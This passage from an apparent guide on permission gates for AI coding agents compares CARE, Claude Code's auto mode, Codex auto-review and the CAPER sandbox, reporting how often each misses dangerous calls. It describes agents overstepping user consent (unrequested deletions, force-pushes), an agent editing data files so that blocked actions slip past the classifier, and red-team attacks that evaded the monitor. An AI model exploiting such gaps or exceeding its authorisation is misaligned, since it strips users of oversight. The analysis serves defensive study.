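Real sessions contain far fewer dangerous commands than this test did. Liu and colleagues estimate CARE's results on 10,000 commands, of which 1% (100) are dangerous. CARE would catch 76 of these, miss 24 and flag about 90 safe commands. If the gate asked a person about each flagged command, there would be about 166 prompts, nearly half of them about dangerous commands. A worst-case label on the shell would lead to a prompt for all 10,000 commands, including the 24 dangerous ones that CARE misses.

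CARE raised more false alarms on three unfamiliar collections of commands, flagging between 8% and 13% of the safe ones. At those rates, the same 10,000 commands would produce roughly 800 to 1,300 false alarms instead of 90. The rates would probably be lower in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately included many harmless commands that look dangerous, such as ones that delete temporary files. In a separate test with 300 ordinary tasks, CARE refused only one command.

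More worryingly, CARE caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands in two of the three collections than in the third. The published figures imply that it caught about 59% of the commands from a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and about 54% of those from an archive of published exploits. It caught 90.8% of the third collection, 250 dangerous commands that the researchers had disguised. In another test, it let through many harmful commands that a language model had written.

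CARE's scores may also not match what the user considers dangerous. Files in the project's own folder have a path score of 0, so CARE mainly protects the operating system and stored credentials. A user most worried about losing a week of unsaved changes would need different path scores. CARE also doesn't take the user's request or the rest of the conversation as input, so its label can't reflect whether the user authorised a command.

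### What to do with an unlisted program

CARE's results depend heavily on the lower threshold, the total below which a command runs. Liu and colleagues varied this threshold in the version without the language model.

| Lower threshold | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% |

The jump between 0.10 and 0.15 is very large for such a small change in threshold, probably because of how CARE scores programs that aren't in its list. Each has a type score of 0.35, which adds `0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105` to the total. If nothing else about the command is suspicious, the command runs under the default threshold but not under the lower one. Network transfers, which add 0.12, also fall between the two thresholds.

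Another of the researchers' tests supports this explanation. They kept the default threshold but doubled the weight of the type score to 0.6, which also pushes unlisted programs and network transfers above the threshold. Both rates were exactly the same as with a threshold of 0.10.

If this is right, much of the trade-off depends on whether to trust programs that nobody has classified. For `manage_files`, distrusting anything unclassified has almost no downside, because the table already contains every action the tool has. But no list of shell programs can be complete, and coding agents often run scripts that exist only in their current project. A gate will produce many needless prompts if it treats all unlisted programs as dangerous, and will miss some real attacks if it treats them as safe.

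A developer can add the programs a project uses to the list, but someone first has to examine each one and decide which of its options are safe.

### Different standards for approving and refusing

A gate's rules also have to interpret each command exactly as the shell will, or the gate may approve one thing while the shell does another. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to design decisions in agent software, compares several ways to reduce this risk.

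The gate should approve a command without a prompt only if it can parse every part with certainty, but it should refuse any command that might match a forbidden pattern. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore describes a design with a strict reading for approvals and a looser one for refusals, although using one parser for both would be simpler. Commands that meet neither standard go to the user, which means more prompts about unusual but harmless commands.

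A redirect sends a program's output somewhere other than the screen, often to a file, which it may overwrite. A strict gate could therefore withhold automatic approval from every command that contains one. But developers also use redirects to discard error messages, which changes no files, and prompting for all of those "trains people to click yes", according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The gate could instead accept a few harmless forms, but it would then have to recognise each of them exactly.

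In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the command checkers of eight production coding agents and found that all eight approved some commands that broke a read-only policy.

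## Having a model judge each call

A fixed rule can recognise a dangerous command only by features that someone anticipated, and it ignores what the user wanted. A language model can read the command together with the user's request, so it may detect that a script the agent wrote two calls earlier deletes a folder, or that a request to tidy some notes doesn't cover emptying the archive. But its answers are harder to predict than a lookup table's, and it can misinterpret what the user meant.

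Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented gate of this kind. Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and several outside groups have tested it.

### Which calls the model judges

Auto mode consults a model about only some of the agent's calls. In March 2026, Anthropic described three tiers:

1. Calls to tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, apart from the broad rules that auto mode sets aside.
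2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, tools from outside servers and edits to files elsewhere.

Auto mode therefore still uses fixed labels for tools that suit them, such as file search. For file edits, it uses a simple rule based on the file's location. It uses the classifier for tools like the shell, whose calls vary too much for a fixed label or a simple rule.

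The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the program. It first compares the action with more than 20 block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then checks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Organisations can change the rules and list the servers and storage they trust.

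The classifier decides whether to allow or block the call; it does not assign a risk class. The decision depends on both how dangerous the call is and whether the user authorised it, so a very destructive command can run if the classifier concludes that the user asked for it.

### What the classifier receives

Claude Code's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them.

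When Anthropic also included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic thinks the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

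The chosen design limits what the classifier can check. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel one called `abc123`. The classifier receives the name but not the list it came from, so it can't check who owns the job, or even whether the agent made the name up.

Authorisation is also hard to trace when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they were a user's messages, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It checks again when the second agent reports back.

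### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to prompting the user.

After a false positive, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt, but no person has to step in. Misses are more serious than under manual approval, at least for a careful user, because nobody reviews a call the classifier has allowed.

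### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the model receives the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the call runs.

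Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both together.

| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The synthetic leaks include sending sensitive data to outside servers and hiding passwords in web addresses.

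Auto mode blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can reduce false positives but can only add misses. If `f1` and `m1` are the first stage's error rates, and `f2` and `m2` are the second stage's rates on the calls that reach it, then

`false-positive rate = f1 × f2`

`miss rate = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2`

From the table, `f2` is about 5% and `m2` is about 11% for overeager actions. So the second stage clears roughly 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

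That trade-off is worthwhile if harmful calls are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with five harmful ones, the first stage alone would flag about 85 harmless calls and catch 4.7 harmful ones on average. Both stages together would block four harmless calls and catch about 4.2 harmful ones. The share of blocks that are correct would rise from about 5% to about 50%.

The 0.4% may understate how often the classifier wrongly blocks a shell command. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads or project edits, which skip the classifier. The more of these there were, the higher the rate among the calls it judged.

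### Most of the examined misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. But it wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. A user might have written "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, without mentioning a force-push. Or the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

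A gate that asked the user about every call classed as "destructive" would have turned each of these misses into a prompt. It would also have prompted the user for every deletion they did want, and they might have approved the bad one anyway. Auto mode avoids those prompts by judging what the user meant, which is harder and is where it most often failed. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

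When Anthropic introduced the feature as a research preview, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow a risky action because intent is ambiguous or context is missing.

The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval assumes a random sample of overeager actions, but the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this test set when tuning the first stage and choosing what to show the classifier, so the result on new cases could be worse.

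### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary of what a user has authorised. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many things they could refer to, and how much was at stake in the environment. For one task, the most explicit wording was "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" and the vaguest was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

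For each request, a fixed policy set which items the agent was allowed to change, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Changing anything else counted as unsafe. The agent worked in an isolated container with simulated versions of the usual commands, and it attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second Claude model compared each action with the policy. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

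| Actions | Unsafe: blocked | Unsafe: allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The simulated services kept their data in files inside the project, such as `jobs.json`. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the data file instead, with no intent to evade the gate. Auto mode lets edits to project files run without a classifier check, so the classifier couldn't have blocked any of them.

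This part of the result depends heavily on the simulation. On a real cloud service, removing a line from a local file wouldn't delete anything from storage. But some projects keep the configuration of live servers in ordinary files, and an automatic process updates the servers to match. Version control is a weak safeguard there, because the change may take effect before anyone reviews it.

Even among the calls it judged, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones. It was more likely to stop a command that deleted many things at once than one that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. Ji and colleagues suspect that it treats breadth as a sign of danger and doesn't check whether each target is authorised, though they warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern. Their suspicion fits the classifier's design, since it doesn't receive the tool results that would show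 who owns what.

Higher stakes made auto mode stricter without making it much more accurate. Between the low-impact and high-impact environments, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. More explicit requests didn't clearly help either. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

### Why 17% and 81% don't conflict

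The two miss rates were measured on different sets of harmful calls. Anthropic's 52 came from ordinary work and stood out enough for someone to refuse or report them. Ji and colleagues created situations in which the right target sat next to several nearly identical wrong ones. Under their policy, cancelling one colleague's test job counts as unsafe, just as a more damaging mistake does.

The 81% also includes file edits that never reached the classifier, so the 70.3% is a fairer measure of the classifier itself, though it still comes from unusually hard cases. One task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

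Neither study shows what share of all harmful calls auto mode misses in everyday work. To measure that, researchers would need to carefully check every action in a random sample of sessions. If five calls in 1,000 were harmful, they would have to examine 100,000 calls to find 500 harmful ones. Both studies found that the classifier has trouble working out how far the user's permission extends, particularly when the agent has chosen the exact target itself.

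### The same tool with different arguments

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode outside coding, on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which involve banking, travel, office work and Slack. For each task, they generated calls that the task didn't need and checked which ones the gate would allow.

In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after the landlord announces an increase. The correct call changes the standing order to 1,200. Auto mode allowed that call but denied the same call with an amount of 0 or 0.01.

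Across all tasks, auto mode allowed 30.1% of the unneeded calls, weighted by how much harm each could do. An irreversible action that affects other people or moves money counts 27 times as much as an unneeded read. A gate that allowed any call to the tools a task requires, whatever the arguments, let through 35.5%, and Progent, which has a model write rules for each task, let through 10.3%.

However, auto mode refused only four to eight of the 316 calls that the tasks permitted, depending on the run, while Progent refused 42.

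The 30.1% includes harmless calls, so it isn't a miss rate for harmful ones. Checking an account balance counts as excess if the task doesn't require it, but auto mode doesn't try to block harmless reads. Without the weights, it allowed 53.7% of the excess calls, so it was noticeably stricter with the dangerous ones.

The test also gave the classifier less context than a real session would. Sharma and colleagues made the agent propose each call by putting an instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, and they left out the steps that would normally have preceded the call. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, which makes sense for a gate that treats the user's messages as authorisation.

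In three runs of the test with the same input, any two runs agreed on 95% to 96% of the calls, so roughly one call in 20 got a different answer between them.

### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

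On these new attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. It doesn't give a separate rate for the unseen ones. If auto mode had initially missed 12% of those too, the new rate would be

`0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078`

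or 7.8%. The improvement would then be nearly as large on new attacks as on the combined set. These attacks were designed to defeat the classifier and were more malicious than what the agent does unprompted, so Anthropic cautions against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine in a team's private repository can be a leak in a public one. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` to check whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

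This partly makes up for removing the tool results. Claude Code collects these facts itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. But the facts cover only certain kinds of command. When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a GPT model as its classifier, the classifier still allowed requested commands that did hidden damage.

Anthropic also introduced hard denials for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Consent given in the conversation no longer counts for these actions, so the classifier can't misjudge it. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

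For other dangerous actions, permission has to be specific. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block unless the user also names the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. This rule addresses the kind of mistake behind most of the misses examined in March. But Anthropic's August results include no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so we don't know how much better the classifier has become at judging consent.

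### Harm in flagged sessions

The study with 1,053 paid testers took place in an artificial setting. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is closer to everyday use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model that graded the sessions scored harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). The two rates count scores of 7 or more. Auto mode had the lower rate at every cut-off Anthropic tested, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 7.

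The difference in rates could depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were the same number of manual and automatic sessions, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, and users chose their own mode.

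About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, which Anthropic calls further evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But false positives alone could explain the figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to examine the blocked calls to know whether the blocks prevented harm.

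### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. By November, it was the default for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. Administrators can turn it off, and sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

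The tiers haven't changed much since March. Anthropic still lets most edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains. The agent now needs the user's permission the first time it reads a file outside the project. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the one Anthropic tested in March. It also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

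Code Mode, an optional feature in which the agent writes a program that calls other tools, brings back the problem of code-execution tools. The classifier judges the program once, before it runs, but doesn't review the individual calls that the program makes. Users can still write rules that block some of those calls or require a prompt.

### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also uses a model to approve calls, but less often, because commands inside its sandbox run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, such as using a blocked network connection or editing a file outside the permitted folders.

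The reviewer also judges calls to MCP tools if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval. For these tools, whether a call is judged individually depends on a fixed label. If a developer wrongly labels a tool read-only, its calls may never reach the reviewer.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how this worked inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions:

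- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox had already made judging unnecessary for more than 90% of actions.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. If all those staff approvals were correct, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. Of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, 0.07% ended in a denial. Anthropic's 0.4% uses a third denominator, so we can't tell from these figures which gate is less disruptive.

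OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's classifier on cases from real sessions. Synthetic cases may be easier, since Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of its synthetic leaks. In a test with hostile instructions, OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. This fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny, which is again a judgement about where to draw the line between risk classes.

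OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives the tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. In the `abc123` example, it could determine from the results whose job it was. But it is also exposed to hostile text in those results and to the agent's account of what it is doing. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and neither company presents its gate as a guarantee.

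After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user. In the version OpenAI documented in spring 2026, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can also select a denied action and approve it for one retry. Because this approval identifies the exact call, the reviewer doesn't have to infer consent from a phrase like "clean up the PR". The reviewer can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

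### Letting the agent rate its own calls

In a simpler design, the agent rates its own calls. The developer adds a risk field to each tool's arguments, the model fills it in when it proposes a call, and the gate prompts the user if the rating is high enough. This takes very little extra compute because no second model has to read the session. The agent has also seen the tool results that Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

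When an agent rates its own calls, one misunderstanding can affect both the call and the rating. An agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for its own may propose deleting it and rate the deletion as low-risk for the same reason. A separate reviewer can make the same mistake, but it assesses the call afresh.

OpenAI keeps the agent and the judge separate because of the agent's incentives. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a model optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Anthropic's experiments offer some indirect support, since its classifier performed worse when it could read the agent's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic didn't test having an agent rate its own calls, so the results don't show how much less accurate that would be.

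A developer who relies on self-ratings can limit the damage by using them only to raise a call's risk class. If a fixed rule classes a command as destructive, the command stays in that class even if the agent rates it safe. The agent can still flag a danger that the rule doesn't cover.

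## When the text of a call does not show its effect

A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` does. Wu and colleagues compare two projects where the agent proposes this command. In one, `clean` deletes only the `build/` folder, which the second half of the command recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history.

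The text of the call is identical in both projects, so any gate that works from the text alone must give both calls the same label. Labeling them reversible lets the agent delete the source code, while labeling them destructive means prompting the user every time the agent clears a build folder. Adding rules, using a better model, or reading the user's request, which is also the same, doesn't solve this. In effect, `make clean` is a multi-purpose tool, and a fixed label for it has the same drawbacks as a fixed label for the shell.

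Such problems also occur in practice. Of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 52 involved a filter that checked a command's wording and not its effect on files. Some of these describe the opposite problem, in which an agent achieves a forbidden effect with a differently worded command.

Even if the gate reads the Makefile, it may not be able to determine what the call will do. The Makefile may run a script that runs another, and the last script may start a compiled program whose source code is no longer on the machine.

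### Why no gate can predict every program

A gate also cannot always determine what code will do by reading it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it ever deletes a file. The same is true of any other question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

A program might carry out a long calculation and then delete `src/`. It deletes the folder only if the calculation finishes, so we could use a perfect checker for deletions to determine whether any given calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve in general.

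Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Whether the program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program can show that it is dangerous, but even a million steps without incident don't prove that the next step is safe.

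Real programs run on finite machines, usually with a time limit. The limit makes the question answerable, because a gate can run the program in a sandbox until time is up and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can always get the answer faster by reading the code. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on itself and, if the checker answers well before the time limit, do the opposite of what it predicted. So a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them, and a faster one must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

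Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Their example is an agent that runs one program, waits for it to finish and then runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes. If memory and running time are limited, a procedure can answer that question, but the general problem is still intractable. They conclude that blacklists, whitelists and guardrails will always be imperfect.

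That is a weaker conclusion than their title suggests, because a gate can be very useful without classifying every program. It can approve the programs it can prove harmless and send the rest to a person, which produces some needless prompts but never approves a harmful program. Pérez-Acle points out that operating systems already reject small extension programs that a built-in checker can't prove safe.

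The difficult programs may also be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them performed a forbidden action. A test that watched the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, while a test that watched 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates don't carry over to agents, because random programs aren't much like the scripts in a software project. But the rates do show that a worst-case theorem gives little idea of how often a check will fail.

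A gate would get `make clean` wrong because it doesn't have the contents of the Makefile. The file may be only ten lines long, and a person who opened it would see the problem at once, so Rice's theorem doesn't explain this error either.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER, which gets that information by running the command in a sandbox and observing the result. The agent works inside an isolated container with its own files and no network connection. For each shell command, CAPER goes through these steps:

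1. It takes a snapshot of the container's files.
2. It runs the command in the container and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It compares the files before and after, and condenses the recording into a short report of the effects.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the report along with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command, then decides whether to allow or block it.
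5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command therefore runs only once, and the agent keeps the results of the run that the approver evaluated. Holding back the output also matters, because the agent can't forget a password once it has read it.

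The report has to be short because the raw recording is mostly noise, such as a program loading its own components. In one of the two benchmarks, the median recording was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also lists what a process had read before it produced output or tried to connect, so the approver can see, for example, if a program opened a password file and then tried to contact a server.

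In one test, the agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine dependency check. The approver blocked it after the report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and had tried to reach outside servers.

The approver considers both what the command did and whether the user's task covers it. Like the classifier in auto mode, it doesn't assign a risk class. But a gate that uses risk classes could assign them based on the same report. For example, it could class a command as destructive if the command removed any file that the build process can't recreate.

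### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

To test whether a gate can recognise hidden harm, Wu and colleagues adapted 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues. In each, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as deploy the project by running a tool. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user didn't mention. The researchers created 102 dangerous tasks by hiding the harmful code in a readable script, behind a Makefile, behind a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program.

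Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and other files, but harmless code in the tool. Blocking the command in the twin is therefore an error. Without the twins, a gate could score well by blocking every unfamiliar tool.

| System | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
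| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

CARE, which scores a command's text mainly with fixed rules, hardly improved on having no gate. It blocked the command in 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and in the same share of their harmless twins. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of each. Neither CARE nor auto mode could tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one. CAPER blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins.

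Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's `gpt-5.6-luna` as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But the same OpenAI model served as CAPER's approver, and when the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with CAPER, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the information it received. Anthropic's model would also have lacked that information, because auto mode doesn't pass the contents of the project's tools to its classifier.

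CAPER's high rate of safe completions comes partly from the reasons it gives the agent. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. Auto mode had allowed the original command, which the user had explicitly requested.

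These tasks are deliberately hard for gates that read text, because none of the harms are visible in the command. The rates don't measure how often agents run such tools in ordinary work. The 102 tasks are variations on 13 projects, each system ran each task once, and the same team built CAPER and the test.

A second benchmark, SABER, has more varied harms, including leaked credentials, weakened security settings and requests that are dangerous because of the state of the project. On its 682 shell tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER, 14.8% with auto mode, 15.0% with CARE and 19.7% with no approval gate. The gap is smaller, probably because more of these harms are visible in the text of the commands. CAPER was also stricter here, blocking 23.7% of commands compared with auto mode's 10.1%. The agent completed 48.6% of the tasks safely with CAPER and 57.4% with no gate. Wu and colleagues corrected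 the benchmark's scoring rules before comparing the systems, but CAPER also had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules.

### Observed effects and predicted ones

An approver that doesn't know what a command will do can still prevent harm by being suspicious, but it may also block many safe commands. When Wu and colleagues gave CAPER's approver the whole conversation but no report, harm in the tasks with hidden damage fell to 17.6%, from 71.6% with no gate, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

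Another test replaced the trial run with a method that used fewer resources. A model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. With these predictions, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with the real report, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

| Approver's information | Harm | Twins blocked: script | Makefile | Chain of scripts | Compiled program |
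|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| With predicted effects | 3.9% | 46.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 100% |
| With observed effects | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The approver blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which is unsurprising because the predicting model couldn't read those programs. But it also falsely blocked almost half of the plain scripts, even though they were short and harmless and the model could read all of them. Wu and colleagues think that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and that the approver tends to block when uncertain.

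Observation doesn't help if the approver misjudges what was observed. With a weaker model as the approver, the report reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The approver had apparently been preventing harm by blocking indiscriminately, and became less inclined to block with a report to read.

When the report left out the changed lines, harm under the stronger approver rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. A deletion is obvious from a list of changed files, but an overwritten file may only seem to have become shorter.

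Zhong and colleagues also let the agent observe effects, but rely on it to judge them. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back all changes until the user accepts them, shows the agent a summary after each command, and lets it return to an earlier state. In their own test of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the job. In one of these, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this to be normal.

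Wu and colleagues tested the same approach with a different agent on their 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% ended in harm. Of the 66 tasks in which the agent went back at least once, three ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never went back. The comparison is slightly unfair to YoloFS, because the researchers judged the files before the final review, when the user could still have rejected the changes, though the user would have had to notice what the agent had missed.

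### What a trial run costs and cannot undo

CAPER's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report. The snapshot and recording added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. If every allowed command took this long, 1,000 of them would add about an hour of waiting. The model calls cost $0.019 per task on SABER, compared with $0.017 without the report.

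The more serious limitation is that restoring the files doesn't undo effects elsewhere. If a command sends an email or deletes data on a remote server, the effect is final before the approver has read anything. CAPER avoids this by cutting off the network, but many real tasks need network access. The operator can allow a connection to a package registry, and CAPER will roll back whatever a command downloads from there, but it can't recall data the command sends.

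Running programs cause a similar problem. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore sandboxes, points out that many agent systems restore the files but not the memory of programs that are still running. A program may then continue with information that no longer matches the files.

Restoring a snapshot can create new risks when an agent uses an outside service. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents issue different calls after a restore, so the service's checks for duplicates can miss them. For example, an agent might make a payment, then repeat it with a slightly different description after the system restores an earlier state. The service may treat the second request as new and charge the user twice.

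A trial run also shows only what the program did on that occasion. It may behave differently at another time or on another machine, and a malicious program may detect the sandbox and wait. CAPER observes the program again whenever the agent runs it, but not when the user runs it later or deploys it to a server. The approver has instructions to look for changes that take effect later, such as a new command in a startup file. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how CAPER worked and tried to evade it, for instance by placing misleading text in a file that the report would quote.

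CAPER covers only shell commands. For other tools, a call's arguments usually show more of its effect, but a deletion on an outside company's server is hard to rehearse because the user can't take a snapshot of that server.

### Calls that are harmless only on their own

Even a gate that labels every call correctly can let an agent do serious harm, because the harm may come from a combination of calls. A label for each call separately can't capture this. For two calls `a` and `b`, it is possible that

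`class(a followed by b) > max { class(a), class(b) }`

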